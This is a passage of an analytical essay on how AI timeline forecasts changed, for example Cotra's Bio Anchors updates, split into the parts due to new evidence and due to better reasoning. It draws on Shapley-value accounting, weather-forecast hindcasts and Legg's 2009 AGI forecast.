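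The label most clearly fits her second reason. She had assumed that a transformative system would have to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do, and that it could learn to do so only by practising on tasks that last for hours. This made training very expensive. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that such training could be much cheaper than she had thought, but she no longer thought it was necessary. If the first transformative systems only have to speed up AI research, they can be coding systems that learn slowly from a huge number of short examples.

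Giving the scaled-up language model its own anchor matters a good deal. Her old anchor for short tasks had an average horizon of about 32 seconds, whereas a language model's is about one second. If model size and the number of examples stay fixed, the shorter horizon makes training 32 times cheaper, which is five halvings of the cost. At the rate she assumed, cheaper chips alone would take twelve and a half years to deliver the same saving. She had considered this possibility in 2020 but had given it less attention.

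Her fourth reason concerned the trends in price, spending and algorithms, which she had simply extrapolated from the past. She now thought that if AI became profitable, investors would fund more research and progress would speed up. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson with the research that developed it, so this is a documented case of someone else's strategy research contributing to a change of mind. She also thanked Shulman and others for the first two reasons, so much of what the table calls reasoning reached her through conversations with people in the field. A ledger should record where each argument came from, because showing that she reasoned better doesn't show that research helped her do so.

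The continued success of scaling was only weak evidence because she had already expected it. Suppose that, if scaling were going to fail, it had a one-in-four chance of visibly failing by 2022. Seeing no failure would raise her confidence in scaling from 80% to 84%. If transformative AI by 2036 requires scaling to work, her probability for it rises from 15% to 15.8%, a gain of less than a tenth of a bit.

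She was less sure how to interpret the benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems. She had no clear prediction to compare with the 2022 results, because a model built on estimates of the brain's computation implied little about which scores to expect. She thought that perhaps the results should have changed her view more.

Hadshar quotes three reasons Cotra gave for correcting her 2020 price of computation, and they need different labels. Cotra's use of a chip's rental price was an error about facts already available, because large companies paid two to three times less. Her assumption that training runs used about a third of a chip's theoretical capacity was accurate at the time, but by 2022 the figure was perhaps a half, which is new evidence. She had also based her estimate on a 2018 chip, and Nvidia released one that was two to three times better value almost immediately after her report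 came out. That release could count as new evidence, but her report had already mentioned the new chip and said it was substantially more powerful. Multiplying the three corrections (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5) gives 9.4, or 3.2 doublings. The rental price accounts for 41% of those doublings. If she should have used the new chip in 2020, errors account for 82%.

Cotra also had reasons for expecting transformative AI later. Companies had done less than she expected to turn language models into products, and a 2022 result showed that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than she had assumed. Some readers argued that the 2022 result should bring AI closer, because it showed researchers how to get better performance from the same computation. One participant explained that the effect depends on what you hold fixed. Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so needing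 more data increased the computation required, whereas a more efficient training method reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Classifying a result as new evidence therefore doesn't determine how much it should move a forecast, or in which direction.

The forecaster is a safer source for such a list than a later summary. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes Cotra's change to faster-than-expected improvement in algorithms and progress in scaling. Anyone relying on that sentence would classify her update as a response to evidence, but she lists continued scaling fifth, after four conceptual reasons.

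### From a ranking to weights

Cotra expressed the change for 2036 as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

She read this as the combined likelihood ratio for her observations and "logical updates" since 2020, and did not separate the two. It is 1.61 bits.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 60% of the 1.61 bits came from reasoning. Reasoning then multiplied Cotra's odds by 3.05 to the power 0.6, which is 1.95, and evidence multiplied them by 3.05 to the power 0.4, which is 1.56. Cotra ranked her reasons but did not weight them, so any percentage split of her update is someone else's estimate.

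Still, the ranking narrows the possibilities, because the four conceptual reasons come ahead of the other three. If no reason weighs more than one ranked above it, those four account for at least four-sevenths (57%) of the total push towards earlier dates, which is their share if all seven weigh the same. Her two reasons for later dates both came from observation, so they offset some of the evidence for earlier dates and make reasoning look even more important.

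We can use the price correction to make a rough check of the ranking, because we can calculate its effect from the model. In the years before 2040, cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together double the effective computation available about every ten months, so a correction of 3.2 doublings is worth about two and a half years. Cotra ranked this correction last. If the other six reasons mattered at least as much, the seven together would bring transformative AI forward by at least seventeen years, but her median moved by ten. Her reasons for later dates explain some of the gap, though she thought them a lot weaker. The first three reasons also overlap, since much of the effect of the second and third comes from the lower bar for transformative AI. Cotra ranked the reasons only "roughly", so the 57% should be treated as rough too.

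The total to be divided also depends on the question. Her odds of transformative AI by 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits, about a third of the change for 2036. A ledger should state the event and date it covers, because a reason that matters a lot for 2036 may matter much less for 2050.

### Updates driven by new models

More recent updates contain less reasoning and more measurement. Many rely on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author, who works on AI safety, moved to later dates. At the start of 2025, the author gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the author lowered this to about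 15%. The odds fell to 0.53 times their earlier value, a loss of 0.9 bits. For the start of 2033, the probability fell from 50% to 45%, a loss of 0.3 bits.

The main reason was the pace of progress in 2025. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. The author still became less confident of early automation because much faster progress had seemed plausible, such as systems that could do eight-hour tasks half the time by then. An observation's effect on a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected, so a ledger with only the entry "progress sped up in 2025" would record the update in the wrong direction. The author also saw a case for becoming more confident about 2033, since a year at or above the trend makes it safer to extend the trend, but thought the disappointment outweighed it.

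The same post shows how easily a standing belief can be mistaken for a reason for a change of mind. The author explains the 15% figure by saying that systems able to do month-long tasks reliably would probably still be more than a year from automating research engineering, and that automating the rest of AI research would take somewhat longer. These estimates help explain why the probability is low, but they explain why it fell only if they had changed since January. The author reports a change only in the chance of reaching month-long tasks by 2028, and this update comes almost entirely from evidence.

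AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) went in the opposite direction. It forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons: they adopted METR's revised test suite, added results for three new models, and shortened their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

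The three new models are plainly new evidence. The revised test suite is harder to label, because it changed the measured trend even for models already known. It is new evidence that METR's research produced, so METR gets credit for bringing it forward, as with the scaling curve. The change in doubling time mixes evidence and reasoning. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited the revised suite, the new models and their own further analysis of existing data, and only the last of these is reasoning. Listing the suite, the models and the doubling time as separate items would also count the first two twice, since their effect came largely through the doubling time.

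Kokotajlo's remaining change is mixed. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, and he now thought one year would be enough. Nobody can read that requirement off a chart, so changing it is partly a matter of reasoning, but the reason he gave was how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that label. Suppose the best system can currently do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three-year tasks takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time of 5.5 months. The new doubling time of 4 months reduces this to 50 months, and lowering the requirement to one-year tasks reduces it to 44. The lower requirement therefore accounts for 6 of the 25 months saved, or 9 if we change it first. Kokotajlo's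 median moved by about a year and a half, because his model has other parts, but the proportions are still useful. If he lowered the requirement because of better reasoning, roughly a quarter to a third of the saving comes from reasoning, and if he lowered it because of Opus 4.6, none of that share does. The number of months attributed to each change, like the number of percentage points, also depends on which change is counted first.

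The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports that the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier, while their modelling and evidence had noticeably improved and they felt somewhat more confident. This exposes a gap in the method, because a ledger that explains only changes of date would be nearly empty. A forecaster who replaces a bad argument for 2030 with a good one has improved her reasoning, even though her date is the same. The ledger should list such changes with a weight of zero, so that readers don't assume a forecaster whose date held steady learned nothing.

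### Causes that people do not list

A ledger can include only the reasons that a forecaster knows about and is willing to state. Cotra was unusually frank about the other causes. She suspected that she had moved too little, because a large change would make people doubt how reasonable she had been in 2020, and because she would gain social credit if her old view turned out to be right. But she also saw pressures towards earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she thought this belief helped many of them justify a career in AI risk. In two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have said they were too short. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast.

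None of this appears among her seven reasons, because social pressure is not a reason to believe anything about AI. It could still have affected the weights. Someone surrounded by people with short timelines will hear more arguments for short timelines, and those arguments may all be good. If so, her ledger will contain only sound reasoning, but it won't show that she would have heard equally sound arguments for longer timelines in different company.

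*Updating my AI timelines* cites the forecaster's own model, a fresh look at the returns to scaling, and the fact that almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines. It says that this last reason justified a substantial change even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. But other people's updates only stand in for whatever evidence or argument moved those people, so they are not a fifth kind of reason.

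Some of the change may come from day-to-day variation in the first forecast. Cotra said that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. If her 15% for 2036 could as easily have been 12% or 18%, the change to be explained would be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.0 bits. That 0.7-bit difference is several times the weight of continued scaling in the example above. Minor reasons for the change are not worth arguing about if this variation mattered more.

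A partial remedy is to ask forecasters to weigh each reason separately before they work out the total. Suppose Cotra had judged that her reasons for earlier dates were worth 2.5 bits and her reasons for later dates 0.4, a net change of 2.1 bits. She actually moved by 1.6. The remaining half a bit would be recorded separately as unexplained, and it would be consistent with her suspicion that she was updating too slowly. This method detects only pressures that act on the final number, not those that inflate the individual weights.

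Reasons are harder to sort when a new system may have prompted the reasoning. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex appeared between Cotra's two forecasts, and they may have made it easier to imagine AI that automates AI research. She presented the idea as the product of thought and discussion, and she may be right, but people don't always know what gave them an idea. If the assistants did prompt it, her top reason should be credited to research and evidence jointly. Her second and third reasons would largely move with it, because both rely on the first. If all seven reasons are weighted equally, the share credited to reasoning alone would then fall from four-sevenths to one-seventh. Her list can't settle this, but it would help to know whether she, or the people she talked to, had made the argument before the coding assistants appeared.

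## Swapping old and new reasoning with old and new evidence

Cotra could list only the reasons she knew about, and we can't tell from her list what she would have believed without them. Another method, which doesn't rely on her account, applies the old reasoning to the new evidence and the new reasoning to the old evidence, then compares the results. An analyst has to construct these two combinations, because in 2020 people applied 2020 reasoning to 2020 evidence, and in 2026 they apply 2026 reasoning to 2026 evidence.

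Suppose someone has managed this for a set of forecasting questions, with these average Brier scores:

| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasoning | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| New reasoning | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The total improvement is 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. We can divide it by starting in the top left cell and changing one thing at a time. If the evidence changes first, it contributes 0.10 and the new reasoning then adds 0.06. If the reasoning changes first, it contributes 0.04 and the new evidence then adds 0.12. Evidence therefore accounts for either 63% or 75% of the improvement, depending on which changes first.

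The two answers differ because the new reasoning gives an improvement of 0.04 on the old evidence and 0.06 on the new. The difference of 0.02 is the *interaction*, the part of the improvement that appears only when both the reasoning and the evidence change. For example, the new reasoning might include a better way of extending scaling curves, which helps more when the curves have more points.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for dividing what several parties achieve together. Each party's share, called its *Shapley value*, is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. With two parties there are only two orders, so evidence gets (0.10 + 0.12)/2 = 0.11 and reasoning gets (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05. The shares always add up to the total, and here each includes half of the interaction.

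The Shapley value is a fair convention, but neither order is the true one. Between 2020 and 2026, people alternated between reading arguments and seeing new systems. Even if every argument had come first, we still wouldn't know how to divide credit for an improvement that needed both. The most informative report gives three numbers: 0.10 for evidence alone, 0.04 for reasoning alone and 0.02 for the part that needed both. The Shapley value is useful when someone wants only one number for evidence and one for reasoning.

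The Shapley value can also hide how much the reasoning and the evidence depend on each other. Neither the flattery essay nor the flattering chatbots changed many minds alone. In an extreme version, the score would be 0.25 in three cells and 0.09 in the fourth, which combines the new reasoning with the new evidence. Each would then have a Shapley value of 0.08, which looks like two separate contributions even though neither had any effect alone.

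The interaction can also be negative. Suppose researchers in 2020 had worked out most of what everyone could see by 2026, so that new reasoning on old evidence scores 0.12, old reasoning on new evidence scores 0.10, and both together score 0.09. Reasoning alone gains 0.13 and evidence alone 0.15, but together they gain only 0.16. Anyone looking back from 2026 would conclude that the research had added 0.01, but a minister who had to decide in 2021 would have gained 0.13 from it. Only the left-hand column matters for decisions that could not wait for the evidence.

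### Rerunning old weather

Weather forecasters routinely fill in the missing cells. A modern forecast starts from observations, which a computer program combines into an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. A model of atmospheric physics then calculates what will happen next. The observations are the evidence, and the program and model are the reasoning. Running a modern system on only the observations available at some past date produces a *hindcast*, a forecast of the period that followed.

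In *The NCEP–NCAR 50-Year Reanalysis*, Kistler, Kalnay and colleagues (2001) did this for half a century of weather. They ran the global system that the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) used in 1995, at half its resolution and otherwise unchanged, on observations from 1948 onwards. It produced eight-day forecasts starting from every fifth day. One of these predicted the Thanksgiving storm of November 1950 in the United States four days ahead. The correlation between the forecast and actual departures from normal weather across the hemisphere was 0.76, which Kistler and colleagues thought remarkably accurate. They also found that a modern system could have given gale warnings up to four days before the North Sea storm of 1953, which broke dikes in Holland and caused thousands of deaths. Forecasters in 1953 had the observations needed for such a warning but lacked the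 methods and computers.

Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005) report in *Global observations and forecast skill*, citing Kistler and colleagues, that with modern methods, forecasts for 1950 to 1970 stay useful for about two days longer in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. They would expect the same improvement in reasoning to help only marginally in the Southern Hemisphere, where there were very few observations before satellites. Forecasts there are now about as good as in the north, mainly because of satellites.

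For their own experiments, Bengtsson and colleagues changed the evidence and kept the method fixed. They used data and software from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting organisation. For the winter of 1990–91, they deleted some of the observations, reran the forecasts, and compared them with forecasts from the full set:

| Observations kept | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
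|---|---|---|
| Surface, balloons and aircraft (typical of 1950–1979) | About 6 hours of skill lost | Starts with the error the full system has at day 3.5 |
| Surface pressure and satellites | About 24 hours lost | About 12 hours lost |
| Surface only (typical of before 1945–1950) | Starts with the error the full system has at day 6 | Little skill at all |

In the north, adding satellites gains six hours if balloons and aircraft are already there, but several days if there are only surface observations. Both are correct measures of what satellites are worth, and they differ so much because satellites and balloons can largely substitute for each other. Strategy research and AI products may often be related in this way, since people can learn early from a good argument what they would later learn from a product.

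The top row also suggests that most of the improvement in forecasts in the north since the 1950s came from better methods. But it slightly overstates how good the old observations were, because it uses a 1990 network with the satellites removed, not the 1950 network.

### Leaks between the cells

Even in meteorology, the old evidence is not quite what people had at the time. Kistler, Kalnay and colleagues (1999) report in *The NCEP/NCAR 50-Year Reanalysis* that the project's archive included many observations that forecasters could not get in real time and that archivists later collected from many countries. Part of the two days may therefore come from recovered records rather than better models. The frozen system also introduced an error in the other direction, because it was tuned to modern observations and so extracted less than it could have from the old ones.

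A change in record-keeping alone can look like progress. When the method is fixed, changes in forecast quality over the years should reflect the observations. Jenne, who headed data support at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), reported that the Northern Hemisphere scores climbed to modern levels in 1973. That year the American centre adopted a new format for encoding observations, and its forecasts at the time became considerably worse, presumably because of coding errors. The reruns, which had software to find and correct such errors, improved sharply in 1974, and Kistler and colleagues attribute this to the new format's greater precision. People at the time could not always use the evidence that is now in an archive.

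A more serious problem is how to decide whether a hindcast was right. Forecasters normally compare a forecast with an estimate of the actual weather made with the same model. Where observations are sparse, the estimate mostly repeats the model's own previous forecast. As Bengtsson and colleagues point out, with no observations at all every forecast would appear perfect. This explains why Southern Hemisphere forecasts in the NCEP–NCAR reruns seem more accurate in the 1950s than twenty years later. AI strategy has the same weakness when people grade an old timeline against the current opinion of the same field.

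### A frozen forecaster for each new year

The remaining cell, old reasoning on new evidence, is also useful to meteorologists, because the weather is less predictable in some years than in others. From the end of 2009, the accuracy of ECMWF's main forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere stayed flat for more than three years, although each new version of the software had performed better in tests. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) compared the main forecasts with those of ERA-Interim, an older version of the system that ECMWF had frozen but continued to run. Between mid-2011 and mid-2012, the frozen system's scores fell because the weather had become harder to predict, and the gap between the two systems widened because the new software had improved.

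AI forecasters could copy this by using a fixed rule to measure how hard each year's questions are. The rule might be that every benchmark score and budget keeps growing as it did over the previous year. If a forecaster's Brier score is 0.18 in both 2024 and 2026, while the rule's score rises from 0.20 to 0.26, she has probably improved. Asking the same questions twice is better, but this method works when nobody did that.

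Frozen rules go out of date. By the time ECMWF introduced a successor to ERA-Interim, its main forecasts used a grid with points 9 km apart, compared with 80 km in the frozen system, and the two differed more in which days they forecast poorly. In *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach tested both reference systems on five-day temperature forecasts. ERA-Interim explained 80% of the day-to-day variation in the main system's errors, and its successor, ERA5, explained 88%. A rule for AI forecasts that used only benchmarks from 2020 would have gone out of date much faster, because AI systems would soon have reached the top score on most of them.

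Freezing a system also lets forecasters learn its recurring errors. ESRL/PSD, a US government laboratory, used a 1998 model to make forecasts for every day since 1979. Once statistically corrected for the model's past errors, its forecasts outperformed uncorrected forecasts from newer versions. Someone with an outdated theory of AI and a long record of her own mistakes might similarly forecast better than someone with a better theory and no record.

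With enough of these comparisons, meteorologists can work out how much each source of improvement contributed to their progress. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, studied thirty years of that progress. They used ERA-Interim to measure how much forecasts improved when only the observations changed. They concluded that better models contributed most, that better estimates of the starting conditions contributed a lot around the year 2000, and that additional observations contributed less. However, all their data came from the satellite era and from outside the tropics, so the observations were good to begin with.

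### What AI strategy lacks

This works for weather because the reasoning is computer code, which anyone can store and run again, and because the atmosphere supplies a new outcome every day. One forecast every five days for fifty years gives about 3,650 forecasts. Computer scientists can make the same kind of swap. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) ran logic-problem solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer. Even there, the test problems had to be hard enough to be interesting but not hopeless for the old solvers or the old machine, and any comparison between software and hardware depends on which problems are chosen.

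Outcomes are scarcer in seasonal forecasting, where meteorologists predict whether the coming winter or summer will be unusually warm or wet. *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades* (O'Reilly, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) found that twenty years of actual forecasts were too few to support meaningful conclusions, so it relied mainly on hindcasts. These showed clear progress in the tropics and patchy progress elsewhere. AI strategy has far fewer forecasts over about the same number of years, and hindcasts can't easily make up for the shortage.

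This swap is hard in AI strategy because most of the reasoning is in people's heads. An expert who tries in 2026 to reason from the evidence of 2020 can't forget ChatGPT, just as Fischhoff's students could not ignore a war's outcome even when he asked them to. A language model whose training data end in 2020 might do better. Knowing what happened may also have shaped the new reasoning. Kistler and colleagues' system had a mild form of this problem, because the 1950 storm had greatly influenced the development of computer forecasting. The problem is severe in AI strategy, because anyone who devised a theory of AI progress in 2025 knew what had happened since 2020. Such a theory would do well on the old evidence even if it were useless for predicting the future.

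### Bio Anchors with measured inputs

Bio Anchors is a rare exception. Cotra wrote her reasoning as a formula with stated inputs, so others can keep the formula and replace the inputs with the values observed since.

Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten does this with figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts with measurements by Epoch AI. The most important quantity is *effective compute*, the computation used in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year in this period, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she left out the lengthening of training runs and badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was 3.0.

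Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve factors of ten in effective compute. In a simplified calculation, if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, crossing that distance takes 21.6 years, until late 2041. If it grows 10.7 times a year, crossing takes 11.7 years, until 2031 or 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033, so that input accounts for most of the error.

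Crox's own calculation used a later model by Tom Davidson, which extends Bio Anchors by allowing AI to speed up AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that capabilities in this framework increase continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. Davidson's version moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Alexander says the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

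Crox changed more than the growth rates, so this is not a clean example of old reasoning on new evidence. He also lowered the estimate of the computation AGI would require, from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of the distance between that level and full automation. He acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data, and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

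His results for each change form a grid of their own. The dates are for AI that can automate the whole economy, which the original model expected around 2040:

| | Original growth rates | Measured growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 | Late 2028 |

(He then allowed for a slowdown in spending and research, which moved the final answer back to about 2030.) Crox thought the growth rates were responsible for about half of the change. That is right if we swap in the new growth rates first, since they then account for about five of the eleven years. If we swap in the lower requirement first, the growth rates account for only three. Averaging the two orders attributes about four years to the growth rates and about seven to the requirement.

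The growth rates are clearly revealed evidence. The requirement is harder to classify, because Crox applied Davidson's framework to an observation about new systems, but that observation was partly an opinion. Old reasoning on new evidence would therefore give late 2034 if only the growth rates count as evidence, and about 2030 if the requirement counts too. Both dates are well before the 2040s, but neither shows that the model is now more accurate about AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. So far, we can score the model only on the growth rates, which have resolved.

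A reader replying to Alexander raised another objection to freezing a model. Social pressure may have influenced Cotra's final date, and if so, she might have adjusted some other input to keep a respectable answer once she had the right figure for algorithms. In that case the frozen formula doesn't show what she would have believed. Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust the figure for algorithms, because there was essentially one study to rely on. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update had found several other ways to make the date earlier. Neither can prove their case, but the formula at least shows what her stated reasoning implied.

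### What Cotra could have known in 2020

The mistake about algorithms may have been an error of reasoning, or the evidence may not have existed yet. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component of her report. Her principal source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best system of 2019 needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, which meant that the amount needed had halved every 16 months.

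A 16-month halving time means efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/16) = 1.68 a year. Cotra used about 1.3 because she suspected the paper overstated the pace for transformative AI. Researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but nobody could yet measure progress towards training a transformative system. She also thought such a system might need progress on several separate problems at once.

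Because growth compounds, these rates are best compared in doublings per year. Cotra's 1.3 is 0.38 doublings, the paper's 1.68 is 0.75, and the measured 3.0 is 1.58. The gap between Cotra's figure and the measurement is 1.21 doublings, and accepting the paper's figure would have closed 0.37 doublings of it, or about 30%. It would have closed about 24% of the gap in total effective compute. In the simplified calculation, the date for AGI would have moved from late 2041 to about the start of 2038.

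Nothing else she cited would have closed the gap either. The same paper included a 13-month halving time for software that solves a standard type of optimisation problem, an improvement of 1.9 times a year. A colleague's reading of an older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, or 1.9 to 1.26 times a year. The most favourable of these figures closes 45% of the gap, and better reasoning from the evidence she had could not have closed the rest.

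But the 30% assumes that reasoning changes first. To reverse the order, we need to know what Cotra would have done in 2020 if someone had handed her the later measurement. She had roughly doubled the halving time in her source, from 16 months to 32. Had she treated the later measurement in the same way, she would have turned 3.0 times a year into 1.73:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Source from 2020 | Later measurement |
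|---|---|---|
| With Cotra's adjustment | 1.3 | 1.73 |
| At face value | 1.68 | 3.0 |

On these figures, new evidence closes 34% of the gap if it comes first, leaving 66% for reasoning. Averaged over both orders, reasoning closes 48%. But Cotra might have adjusted the later figure less, because it came from language models, which are closer to transformative AI than image classifiers are. If she had not adjusted it at all, the new evidence would have closed the entire gap. Reasoning's share when it comes second could therefore be anywhere from zero to 66%, depending on our guess about how much she would have adjusted the figure.

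Leaving out the adjustment would not clearly have been better reasoning, either. Alexander explains that later research found the speed of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so most of the possible gains had already been made, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier. That is a good argument for adjusting the figure in the opposite direction. Cotra's argument was also sensible, and she told readers that some of them would disagree. Calling it an error because of the later measurements comes close to hindsight bias.

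### If algorithms improved even faster

The measured figure of 3.0 is itself uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computation. Its median is about 10 times a year, but individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and the paper considers the method quite unreliable. The higher the true figure, the less Cotra could have gained by accepting her source:

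| True growth in efficiency per year | Share of the gap closed by the 2020 paper |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 10 | 13% |

There may be no single true figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from better algorithms depends on how much computation one uses. It discusses an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, or 2.7 times a year. In a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20 times, or 1.35 times a year. Cotra's figure of 1.3 times a year would have been nearly right for a small system, but it was wrong for the large ones she wanted to forecast.

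The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gain (in logarithms, at the scale of 2023) to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, three years before Bio Anchors. Most of the algorithmic progress that Cotra missed may therefore have come from an invention that already existed but gave a large advantage only as training runs grew. A well-funded group could have trained both types of network at several sizes in 2020 and checked whether the gap widened. Under the rule for measurements, the group would have earned credit for the years by which it brought the finding forward.

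This result also undermines the division of effective compute into two separate factors. If better algorithms help more in larger training runs, some of the growth comes from computation and algorithms together, and the share credited to each depends on which is added first.

### Critics who saw the problem

Some people criticised the right part of the model without waiting for the measurements. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, mainly argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. Alexander thinks this objection turned out not to matter much. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and very little research, so readers should trust the results even less.

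This is improved reasoning on old evidence, since he needed only Cotra's own report. But he said the input was unreliable without saying in which direction it was wrong, so a reader who took his advice would have widened her range of dates without necessarily moving the middle. In the simplified calculation, the figures Cotra cited for algorithms, from 1.26 to 1.9 times a year, give dates for AGI from 2036 to 2042. A reader would have reached the early 2030s only by also allowing for rates that nobody had yet measured.

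Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more specific criticism. He predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also argued that her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, instead of probability distributions that change over time. He had two more years of data than Cotra when he made his prediction, so it partly reflects new evidence. But anyone could have objected to the fixed values in 2020, without that data. That objection was important because Cotra spread her uncertainty over how much computation AGI needs, and her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

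Yudkowsky's objection was different, because better estimates of the inputs would not have answered it. He distrusted the comparison with the brain and expected a new approach to AI that would not fit under "algorithmic progress". Alexander thinks no such shift had happened by early 2026. In his view, the models that reason at length before answering, which began to appear in 2024, visibly changed the trend but were not a new paradigm.

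Yudkowsky also had an argument that did not depend on which approach would succeed. If deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would look for something else in the meantime, and might find it. Suppose deep learning has a 40% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and an undiscovered approach has an independent 25% chance. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55%. Anyone could have made this calculation in 2020, and it gives an earlier date than a model of deep learning alone. Alexander calls the argument basically right, though so far the early progress has come from deep learning. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving a reason to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did, but his argument did not show that her figure for algorithmic progress was less than half the true one.

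## What could have been concluded from the evidence of the time

The early critics of Bio Anchors found real weaknesses in the model using only what was public in 2020, but none of them worked out how fast algorithms were improving. It is hard to tell how much more anyone could have concluded then by reasoning well, because nearly everyone who now reasons well about AI has also seen what happened. One way to estimate this is to look for people who reached a view early, since they prove that it could be reached with the evidence of the time. Another is to ask a language model whose training data end before the later evidence appeared.

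The *lead time* of a view is the time between someone stating it and the decisive evidence appearing. Suppose a linguist wrote in June 2019 that machines would soon hold a conversation. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 settled the matter, the linguist's lead time is three years and five months. If OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in May 2020, should already have settled it, the lead time is eleven months. Anyone who reports a lead time should therefore say which evidence they count as decisive.

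A long lead time proves little on its own, because someone who predicts every year that conversing machines are two years away will eventually be right. An early statement is evidence of what reasoning could have achieved only if it meets four conditions. It must be reliably dated and specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. Its author must have argued for it from evidence that was public at the time, because a lucky guess or a tip from inside a laboratory doesn't show what others could have inferred. It also must not have been picked in hindsight from many incompatible guesses.

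### Legg's forecast

At the end of 2009 Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published his yearly review of his own predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the average of his distribution, and a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported the same figures that December, which confirms when the forecast was made. Legg left the forecast unchanged in 2011 and described it as a log-normal curve, which has a longer tail towards later dates.

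A curve with that peak and that average has its midpoint near the end of 2026. About half of Legg's probability therefore covers dates that have already passed, and there is no agreement that human-level AGI has arrived. He also predicted that sceptics would deny its arrival, which makes his forecast harder to score. In 2010, an imaginary rival could have given 1% to each year until 2060. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Legg gave that outcome 50% and the rival gave it 83%, so the evidence so far slightly favours the rival. If AGI then arrives between 2027 and 2029, the likelihood ratio for that period will be 6 in Legg's favour, because he gave those three years about 18% and the rival gave them 3%.

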